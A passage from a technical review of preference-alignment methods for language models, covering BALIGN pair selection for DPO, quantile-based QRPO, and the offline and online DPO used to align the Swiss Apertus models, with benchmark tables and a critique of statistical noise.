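| 150 tokens, a = 0.02 | 50 tokens, b = 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 tokens, a = 0.02 | 100 tokens, b = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 tokens, a = 0.03 | 50 tokens, b = 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, the policy has made every token in both responses about 2% more likely. It has learned nothing about which response is better, yet its loss is the same as in the second row. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already argued that DPO is sensitive to length, and changed the loss to reduce this sensitivity. BALIGN keeps the DPO loss unchanged and instead avoids pairs of unequal length.

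Kim and colleagues also argue that a large length difference inflates the gradient. But the gradient sums contributions from every token in both responses, so total length matters too, which BALIGN does not account for. It assigns a length risk of zero both to a pair of 500-token responses and to a pair of 20-token responses.

The third feature is vocabulary. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in the whole collection. BALIGN uses it to compare each pair's prompt and chosen response with a set of general-capability texts, and takes the average similarity. BALIGN argues that training on texts with similar vocabulary updates the same parameters, so the texts interfere with each other.

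However, two texts that use the same parameters can push them in the same direction. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, so training on familiar text can protect an ability as well as disturb it.

### From features to a selection

The risk score for the reference margin is

α · max(0, −Δp) + (1 − α) · max(0, Δp)

With α = 0.25, a margin of +0.4 has a risk of 0.3 and a margin of −0.4 has a risk of 0.1. The length score has the same form, with a setting γ in place of α. The vocabulary score is simply the similarity. BALIGN rescales each score so that the lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then adds them:

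total risk = margin score + length score + λ · vocabulary score

It keeps a fixed share of the pairs with the lowest totals, by default 5%.

Rescaling by the extreme values makes the balance between the features depend on outliers. Suppose the responses in one pair differ in length by 1,000 tokens, and those in all the other pairs by less than 100. With γ = 0.5, all those other pairs have a length score below 0.1, and the selection depends mostly on the other two features.

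### Testing each feature separately

Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, by each risk score in turn. They divided each ranking into five equal buckets and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. The loss in the table is the average drop on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, IFEval and ARC-Challenge. The gain is the increase in the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. Both are in percentage points.

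| Bucket | Loss: margin | Loss: length | Loss: vocabulary | Gain: margin | Gain: length | Gain: vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 3.46 | 2.95 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.61 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 3.12 | 1.67 |

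The reference margin has the clearest relationship with capability loss, which rises from each bucket to the next. Most of the rise comes in the last bucket, so the main benefit probably comes from avoiding the most extreme fifth of the pairs. The alignment gain peaks in the middle bucket. When pairs are grouped by length, capability loss rises overall but dips in the fourth bucket, and the alignment gain has no clear trend.

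For vocabulary, the gain falls from the second bucket onwards, but the loss has no trend. The lack of a trend in the loss contradicts the interference argument, which implies that the most similar pairs should do the most damage. A simpler explanation for the falling gain is that the held-out pairs are everyday conversations, and training pairs that resemble benchmark questions teach the model less about such conversations.

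The vocabulary results also give a rough idea of the noise. If vocabulary has no effect on capability loss, the differences of up to 0.7 points between the vocabulary buckets have other causes, including chance. The rise across the first four margin buckets is about as large.

### Training on 5% of the pairs

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each separately on about 44,000 helpfulness pairs and about 43,000 harmlessness pairs. They compared BALIGN with training on all the pairs, on a random 5%, and on 5% chosen by each of nine other methods. The table includes three of those nine methods. OGS selects examples whose gradients do not conflict with existing abilities, while Selective DPO and PD select only for alignment gain. Each cell gives the capability loss, then the alignment gain.

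| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| OGS | 1.07 / 2.09 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
| Selective DPO | 5.18 / 5.64 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| PD | 4.19 / 4.61 | 1.45 / 3.46 | 3.26 / 9.72 | 0.72 / 5.43 |
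| BALIGN | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN had the lowest loss in all four cases and the highest or second-highest gain. Kim and colleagues also varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and reported that BALIGN had the best trade-off throughout.

Comparing BALIGN with training on all the pairs overstates the benefit of its selection method, because training on a subset also means fewer updates. Every run made three passes through its data in batches of 128 pairs, which is about 1,000 updates for the full dataset and 50 for a 5% subset. Selecting pairs at random was enough to remove more than half of the capability loss.

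Training on fewer pairs is not enough to prevent capability loss, though. Models trained with Selective DPO, which used as few pairs as BALIGN, lost about as much capability as models trained on all the pairs, and Qwen lost more when trained on harmlessness. Selective DPO leaves out pairs that are too difficult for the model, which *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* found to degrade performance. The easy pairs that remain probably include many with the large positive margins that BALIGN avoids. After training on helpfulness, Llama lost 12 points on IFEval and almost 6 on GSM8K with Selective DPO, but only 2 on IFEval and none on GSM8K with BALIGN. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that the choice of pairs affects capability loss.

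Removing one score at a time suggests that the features have different effects. For Llama on helpfulness, the gain fell from 4.61 to 2.39 without the vocabulary score, to 3.37 without the margin score, and to 4.31 without the length score. For Qwen on helpfulness, removing the length score raised the loss from 0.38 to 1.54.

BALIGN has an advantage in these tests because its vocabulary score uses samples from the same kinds of datasets as the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also chose α, γ and λ on held-out validation data, while random selection has no parameters to tune. The results therefore provide little evidence about abilities outside the five benchmarks, such as translation.

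The best settings also differed between the two models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that a pair's usefulness depends on the model and the training method, so a selection that works for one model may not suit another.

### One small benchmark and one run per setting

BALIGN causes a smaller average capability loss than random selection, but most of the difference comes from HumanEval, which makes up a fifth of the average despite having only 164 programming problems. Llama solved 12 fewer of these problems after training on random helpfulness pairs, and 3 fewer after training on pairs selected by BALIGN. Without HumanEval, the difference in average loss nearly disappears.

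| | Random, five benchmarks | BALIGN, five benchmarks | Random, without HumanEval | BALIGN, without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 2.09 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of about four percentage points for a model that solves half of HumanEval. The error falls to one or two points only if researchers compare models on the same problems and average over several answers to each. A four-point change on HumanEval changes the five-benchmark average by 0.8 points, which is larger than BALIGN's advantage in three of the four cases.

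Kim and colleagues report one result per setting. They had the models choose the most likely token at every step, which they say eliminates randomness from the results, but training is still random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and generated answers the same way, and changing only the random seed for SFT moved the score by 7.7 points.

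DPO results can vary much less between runs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with five different seeds. The standard deviation was 0.5 points on GSM8K, 0.6 on IFEval and 0.3 for the average of four benchmarks. Five runs with the same seed varied about as much. They treat 0.8 points as the smallest meaningful difference on their benchmarks. By that standard, only BALIGN's 1.23-point advantage for Llama on helpfulness would count, and that advantage depends on HumanEval.

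A single run per setting can also easily miss occasional collapses. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen for uncertain prompts and a large gap in implicit reward, using online DPO with three seeds per setting. When a weak reward model labelled harmlessness data for Gemma-2B, random pairs lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 12.35 points (standard deviation 14.08), and selected pairs lowered it by 0.39 (standard deviation 0.84). With a stronger reward model, random pairs did slightly better than selected ones on the benchmarks for all three models tested. Selection may therefore help mostly by preventing rare failures.

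### Ranking pairs and writing answers

The evidence that BALIGN improves alignment more than random selection does is stronger, at least for harmlessness. Its advantage is 3.8 points for Llama and 4.9 for Qwen, and the test set is large enough that the standard error is about one point per model. But the trained models still ranked only 56.1% and 52.5% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, up from below 50%.

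The measure compares the total probabilities of the two responses, and every additional token lowers a response's total. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that this penalises chosen responses when they are longer. They also derive how far the DPO loss must fall to correct a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. If c is the rejected response's lead in log-probability under the reference model, the loss must reach

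−log σ(β · c)

The loss starts at 0.693. At β = 0.1, correcting a pair's ranking requires the loss to fall only to 0.60 when c is 2, but to 0.05 when c is 30. In their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ranked training pairs when the validation loss was lowest. A rise in ranking accuracy may therefore come mostly from pairs whose two responses had nearly equal probabilities under the reference model, and correcting those pairs may barely change what the model writes.

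Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, then moved in opposite directions as it drifted away. BALIGN's short runs probably stay close enough for ranking accuracy to be a fair guide to win rate, but the full-data runs, with 20 times as many updates, may not. A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate either. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the model with the lower loss wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while the one with the higher loss wins 67%.

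Kim and colleagues report no win rates, so their results don't show that BALIGN's models write better answers than models trained on random pairs. A win rate would show this only if the judge were reliable. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B ended up producing only empty responses on the sampled prompts, yet its win rate was still above 70% when judged by the reward model.

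## Regressing on reward scores: QRPO and the first Apertus models

DPO uses only which response in a pair is better, even when a reward model has scored both. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) proposed QRPO, which trains on each response's score separately and still needs no new samples during the run. A Swiss project then used QRPO to align the first two Apertus models. The smaller model improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks during alignment.

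### What a pair leaves out

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt at 9 and 8, and two responses to another prompt at 3 and 2. DPO treats these pairs alike. It pushes down the response that scored 8, which may be better than anything the policy usually writes, and pushes up the poor response that scored 3 because the alternative was worse. DPO also ignores the size of the difference between the two scores in a pair.

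Matrenok and colleagues argue that relative signals also contribute to likelihood displacement, whereas scoring each response separately can set a definite target for its probability.

### Why single scores were hard to fit

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective provides such a target. For a single response, it can be written as

β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

In principle, one could replace π* with the policy and train it by regression until the two sides match. But the right-hand side contains the normaliser Z(x), which cancels only in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

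Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own responses. It can't be estimated from a few samples when rewards have a long upper tail, because the exponential gives rare, high-reward responses so much weight. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1, a response one standard deviation above the mean counts e^10, or about 22,000, times as much as an average one. The result depends almost entirely on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference model would write roughly once in 10^23 attempts. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

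### Replacing scores with ranks

QRPO avoids the estimate by changing the reward to one whose distribution is known in advance. It has three steps:

1. Before training, sample n responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. For each training response, compute its quantile q, the share of these reference samples that score no higher than it does.
3. Train the policy by regression, with q as the reward.

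If the reference model writes a new response, that response has a 10% chance of falling in the top tenth of the model's own responses, a 10% chance of falling in the next tenth, and so on. Its quantile is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. This turns the normaliser into a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

It is the same number for every prompt. The loss for one response is then

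L = (q − β · log Z − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²

The training responses can come from any source. The reference samples are drawn only once, so the training itself can be fully offline.

Ranks also remove the problem of comparing scores across prompts. Adding a constant to all the scores on a prompt, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves every q unchanged, and a given β means the same thing with any reward model.

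The formula for Z requires scores with few ties. Suppose a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, and 30% of the reference model's answers are right. Every right answer then has a quantile of 1 and every wrong one has a quantile of 0.7, so the quantiles are far from uniformly distributed. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for such rewards.

Ranking loses some information too. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have the same order as scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.21. QRPO measures how good a response is relative to the reference model's responses, so the distance between two scores matters only if reference samples fall between them. If the policy becomes much better than its reference model, most of its new responses will have a quantile near 1, and the ranks will no longer distinguish them.

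### The targets at β = 0.1

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β · log Z is about 0.77. Subtracting 0.77 from the quantile and dividing by β gives the target for the log-ratio.

| Quantile | Target log-ratio | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.3 | 10 times higher |
| 0.9 | +1.3 | 3.7 times higher |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | −2.7 | 15 times lower |
| 0.1 | −6.7 | 810 times lower |

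Only responses in the top 23% should become more likely. QRPO makes both responses in a pair more likely if their quantiles are 0.95 and 0.9, and makes both less likely if their quantiles are 0.5 and 0.3. In either case, DPO would make the better response more likely relative to the other.

These targets resemble best-of-n selection near the top of the ranking. Matrenok and colleagues note that the optimum approximates best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here. Picking the best of 11 samples makes a response at quantile 0.9 about 3.8 times as likely, close to QRPO's 3.7. But it makes a median response 93 times less likely, compared with 15 times under QRPO.

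The gradient of the loss is

−2β · (q − β · log Z − β · log(π/π_ref)) · ∇ log π(y|x)

At the start of training the log-ratio is zero, so each response has a weight proportional to q − 0.77. This weight works much like A-LoL's advantage, except that QRPO keeps the responses with negative weights. The weight shrinks to zero as the log-ratio approaches its target, so the loss stops lowering a bad response's probability once it has fallen far enough. But the loss sets targets only for the recorded responses, so it still depends on how the network generalises which other responses gain the probability they lose.

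### Other ways around the normaliser

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, had already proposed the same regression on single scored responses, under the name direct reward optimisation (DRO). DRO learns the normaliser instead of deriving it, by training a second network alongside the policy to estimate V(x), which stands for β · log Z(x). In A-LoL, V(x) is the average score instead.

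Richemond and colleagues prove that the correct policy and the correct V are the only joint optimum, provided the data cover everything the reference model could write. In practice, errors in V directly affect the policy. If V is too low by 0.1 at β = 0.1, the target probability of every response to that prompt is about 2.7 times too high. In experiments on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to three billion parameters, DRO did better than KTO, another method that learns from single responses. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparison because it needs the second network and had no public implementation.

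REBEL, a method from 2024, keeps the pairs and removes the normaliser by subtraction, as DPO does. But it fits the actual difference between the two scores:

L = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))])²

Its developers designed it for repeated rounds of sampling, though it also works on fixed data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss offline to address a flaw in DPO. If each pair appears in the data with only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows towards infinity, and β only slows the process. A reward model instead gives a finite target for this gap. If the scores differ by two points and β is 0.1, the target is 20. But this loss doesn't rule out likelihood displacement either.

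Since the reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that trains against several reward models at once and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets built so that people seemed to prefer long or short summaries. The methods did better than DPO when the data had such a bias and about as well when it did not.

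### Results in chat and programming

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods: QRPO, DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length. They started from a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a Mistral model with seven billion, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning or on preferences. For chat, they used UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air, a dataset of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM and used a validation set to choose which model to keep for each method. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

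| Model and data | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO had the highest win rate in three cases and tied for it in the fourth, but it never led the best rival by more than 2.8 points. This lead more likely came from QRPO's fixed target for each response than from the finer detail in the scores. REBEL uses the exact score differences and did no better than DPO overall. On Magpie-Air, QRPO had only one response from the reference model per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1 and showed only whether the training response beat that one.

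More reference samples helped when the training responses came from the starting model. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples were enough, because most of those responses scored near or above the top of the reference model's range.

Matrenok and colleagues also examined length bias by comparing the length of each response with its implicit reward. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's on average, but its trend was just as strong. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that this resistance was lost when its scores were reduced to binary labels.

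A weaker length trend doesn't guarantee short answers, though. The win rate of the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length correction, which suggests that its answers were long. DPO's win rate in the same setting rose from 34.3% to 39.4%.

The programming experiment used problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. The starting model wrote 20 solutions to each of about 2,600 training problems, and the reward for each solution was the share of tests it passed. On a final test set of about 114 new problems, the starting model passed 20.9% of the tests on average. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%, while SFT on correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%. With so few test problems, the 2.5-point difference between QRPO and DPO is weak evidence that QRPO is better.

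### Small values of β and untrained abilities

Matrenok and colleagues did not measure whether their chat models lost other abilities, but they expected some of their best settings to cause such losses. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003. At β = 0.01, a response must score in the top 5% of the reference model's responses to gain any probability, and at β = 0.001 it must score in the top 1%. At these settings, training mostly lowers the probability of the recorded responses and relies on the network to shift that probability to better ones.

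In one dataset of pairs, the better responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.77, the better responses became more likely and the worse ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. With a small β, the models improved quickly at first and then deteriorated sharply.

A study that tests only chat may miss the damage this does elsewhere. Matrenok and colleagues therefore consider such settings unsuitable for training a general assistant, and recommend several rounds with a larger β and new samples in between. They show that N rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/N, assuming that the reward stays the same. But the reward changes if QRPO ranks responses against the updated model after each round. At β = 0.1, the best response can then become 10 times as likely in each round, or 100 times as likely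 after two rounds, while a single round at β = 0.05 would allow only a factor of 20. Repeated rounds can therefore move the model further than the formula implies, although developers can use the new samples to check how the model is changing.

### Aligning the first Apertus models

Apertus is a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which publish the training data and code along with the models. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After pretraining, both were trained with SFT on about four million examples and then aligned with QRPO. QRPO's three developers also worked on Apertus.

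The team used different sources of scores for ordinary and contested prompts. A language model first sorted the prompts into about 381,000 ordinary ones, many of them technical, factual or mathematical, and about 73,000 on which people's values differ. The model agreed with human labels 73% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other on only 66% of the items.

For the ordinary prompts, the scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters trained on 26 million preference pairs. For the contested prompts, a judge model, Qwen3-32B, rated each response from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles on matters such as neutrality, privacy and human control. It then compared the five highest-rated responses with one another. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those who took a position on a charter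 principle agreed with it. QRPO could use both kinds of score without putting them on a common scale, because it needs only their order.

The team collected responses to the prompts from five Llama and Qwen models and sampled ten per prompt from Apertus after SFT. For each ordinary prompt, they chose two responses for training, one that scored higher than all ten of Apertus's own and one that scored below the 20th percentile of those ten. The better response therefore had a quantile of 1 and the worse one a quantile of about 0.2 or less. This selection removed nearly all the gradations in quantile that QRPO could have used, so here QRPO again differed from DPO mainly in having a fixed target for each response.

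The team set β for each response to 5 divided by its number of tokens. For a response of 167 tokens this gives 0.03, which is about the average in the data and 100 times the value that had worked best in the chat experiments. At this value, a response with a quantile of 1 should become about 33 times as likely, or 2% more likely per token. A response with a quantile of 0.2 should become about 13% less likely per token. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smaller model, a tenth of its rate in SFT, and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the larger one, a twentieth of its rate in SFT.

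In preliminary comparisons, QRPO and DPO performed about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter model. Dividing by length helped both methods.

### Scores before and after alignment

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next generation of models, includes scores for the first-generation 8-billion-parameter model after SFT and after alignment. Both sets of scores come from the same tests, run in the same way, so the differences measure the effect of the alignment stage.

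| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After alignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 58.9 | 61.7 | +2.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 54.5 | 56.7 | +2.2 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 72.3 | 73.8 | +1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 54.1 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 25.4 | 32.4 | +7.0 |
| DROP | Reading | 42.7 | 44.8 | +2.1 |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 60.1 | 68.4 | +8.3 |
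| Multi-IF | Instructions over several turns | 59.7 | 65.8 | +6.1 |
| AlpacaEval | Chat | 5.1 | 12.9 | +7.8 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 56.6 | 62.6 | +6.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 15.2 | 18.2 | +3.0 |
| MathQA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 37.5 | 38.0 | +0.5 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 65.0 | 69.2 | +4.2 |
| MBPP | Programming | 36.0 | 39.0 | +3.0 |
| MGSM | Mathematics in several languages | 43.9 | 46.5 | +2.6 |
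| ToxiGen | Recognising hateful statements | 78.5 | 70.1 | −8.4 |

The average score rose from 47.8 to 51.0. The tests of chat, instruction following, truthfulness and hateful statements measure behaviour that alignment was meant to change. The other 11 scores all rose, by an average of 3.1 points, so the capability loss as Kim and colleagues define it was negative. Some of the smaller gains may be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to raise all 11 scores.

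This result does not show that QRPO itself protects a model's abilities. The training included mathematical and technical questions, and many of the better responses came from stronger models, so the alignment stage probably taught some of the skills that the benchmarks test. By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts alone sharply lowered mathematics scores. Separating the effect of QRPO from that of the data would require comparing the aligned model with a model trained by SFT on the same good responses. The low learning rate and fairly large β may also have helped preserve the aligned model's abilities.

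The only decline was on ToxiGen, a safety test, although safety was one aim of the alignment. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model began to miss hateful statements or to flag harmless ones.

### Why base-model scores are no substitute

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report benchmark scores for the pretrained and the aligned models. The pretrained models went through SFT before alignment, so a difference in scores could come from either stage.

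The scoring also changed. For the pretrained models, the team measured which answer option the model assigned the highest probability. For many tests of the aligned models, including MMLU, the model had to write its answer. These are different tasks, because a model can assign the correct option the highest probability but fail to write it in the expected form.

The comparison can be misleading, as it is for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 59.8 after pretraining and 74.6 after alignment, but most of that gain probably comes from a change in how the test was scored, such as a correction for the length of the answer options. The scores of another open model, OLMo 2 7B, rose from 60.4 to 77.5 between the same two tables, despite different post-training. When Xu and colleagues tested Apertus the same way before and after alignment, it gained only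 1.5 points.

Scores for the same aligned model can differ considerably between reports. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 on MathQA and 49.7 on DROP in the first Apertus report, but 38.0 and 44.8 in the later one. Both differences are larger than the changes that alignment made on these tests.

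## Fixed data against fresh samples: Apertus 1.5

For the second generation of Apertus, the Swiss team replaced QRPO with DPO, which they ran both offline, on fixed responses from other models, and online, on responses the policy generated during training. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on the same prompts and reports scores on dozens of benchmarks, most of which preference training did not target.

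Apertus 1.5 has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both went through SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then DPO. The models can write out their reasoning before answering, but the team turned this off during DPO and for all the scores below.

### Building the fixed pairs

The prompts came from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Olmo 3 project that covers chat, programming, mathematics, science, precise instructions and safety. The team discarded the dataset's responses and labels. After it removed examples that overlapped with benchmarks or were too long, 245,898 prompts remained.

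Each of 24 models, with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters, answered the prompts once, for a total of about 6.2 million responses. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, rated every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team did not simply take the digit that the judge considered most likely. It used the probability p_k that the judge gave to each digit k:

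score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

If the judge gives a rating of 5 a probability of 0.7 and a rating of 4 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.7. A response's final score was its average over the four qualities. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

Melikidze and colleagues had compared several pairing rules and found this best-against-worst rule the strongest, possibly because the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either of them is. The 24 models were so unequal that the gaps were large, with chosen responses averaging 4.90 and rejected ones 1.13. Three small models supplied 73% of the rejected responses. Most pairs therefore contrast a strong model's good answer with a weak model's bad one, and contain little information about what separates a good answer from a slightly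 better one.

The judge was also one of the 24 models and supplied 21.6% of the chosen responses, more than any other model. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that the judge favored its own responses.

### Making pairs during training

Online DPO uses the same prompts but creates the pairs as it goes:

1. Take a batch of prompts.
2. Let the current policy write 12 responses to each prompt (8 for the larger model).
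3. Score the responses with a judge model.
4. Pair the best response to each prompt with the worst.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss and start again with new prompts.

On average, the best of 12 samples beats about 92% of the policy's responses to the same prompt, and the worst beats about 8%. As the policy improves, both responses in a typical pair improve too, so training keeps contrasting good and bad examples of the model's current responses.

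To save time, the online runs used a smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which scored only helpfulness. This was probably no disadvantage, because the smaller judge matched or beat the larger one on three tests of judging when both scored helpfulness. On the hard part of one test, which checks whether a judge puts style before substance, the smaller judge scored 80.9% and the larger one 67.9%.

| | Offline, 70B | Online, 8B | Online, 70B |
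|---|---|---|---|
| β | 25, divided by response length | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Prompts per update | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Updates | 1,921 | 948 | 474 |
| New responses per prompt | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The values of β are closer than they look, because for a 250-token response, dividing 25 by the length gives 0.1. But the two methods also differ in the judge, the exact loss, the learning rate and the source of the responses, so a difference between their results may not be due to fresh sampling.

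The team chose the offline settings in experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 model after SFT. The best of 60 runs with the ordinary DPO loss raised the average of 16 benchmarks from 47.8 to 51.9, but half of that gain came from AlpacaEval, and the ToxiGen score fell by 14 points. The best run that divided β by length averaged 53.4 and improved 14 of the 16 scores, so fixed responses from other models did not cause a broad loss of ability. However, the team selected that run using the same benchmarks, so its scores are somewhat inflated.

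### Instruction following from one checkpoint

The methods differ most clearly in how well the trained models follow precise instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. The team applied offline DPO, online DPO or reinforcement learning to the same SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the reinforcement learning runs, programs checked whether each response obeyed its constraints. The online DPO run in this comparison used 8 responses per prompt.

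| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Offline DPO left the IFEval score unchanged, while online DPO raised it by about six points. Online DPO matched reinforcement learning, even though the judge rated only helpfulness and no program checked the constraints.

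The way the pairs were made may explain this. A strong model's answer and a weak model's failure differ in so many ways that a missed word limit rarely decides which is better. Eight responses from one model are much more alike, so obeying the constraint more often decides which is best and which is worst.

The absolute IFEval scores are less impressive than they seem, because the team's SFT data included constraints from that benchmark. The released model scored only 35.3 on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions. But every row in the table starts from the same SFT checkpoint, so the overlap with IFEval does not explain the difference between offline and online DPO.

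### Offline, online or both

Two broader comparisons also tested combinations of the methods. In sequential training, online DPO started from a model already trained with offline DPO. In mixed training, every online update also included 256 offline pairs. Each comparison started from a different intermediate SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model, taken before any reinforcement learning, so scores are comparable only within a column.

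| | 16 benchmarks | 33 development benchmarks | 6 held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 51.7 | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline | 55.4 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online | 56.1 | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 57.1 | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixed | not tested | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The last two columns describe the same models. The team used the development benchmarks to make decisions about training and the held-out ones to check the results.

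Online training had a slightly higher average than offline training in every column, but the advantage depends on which benchmarks are in the average. On the 33 development benchmarks, the advantage was 0.6 points. Online training scored 13.6 points higher on SQuADv2, a reading test, and 11.3 points lower on AlpacaEval. The advantage in the larger comparison disappears if we average only the 16 benchmarks from the smaller one.

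The 16-benchmark comparison also contained a software error. The supposedly online runs took all their samples from the model as it was at the start of the run, so they were really offline training on the model's own responses. Their average score still rose, but at the best learning rate, HumanEval fell from 79.3 to 70.5 and DROP, a reading test, fell from 47.4 to 36.3. Both scores also fell at the other two learning rates.

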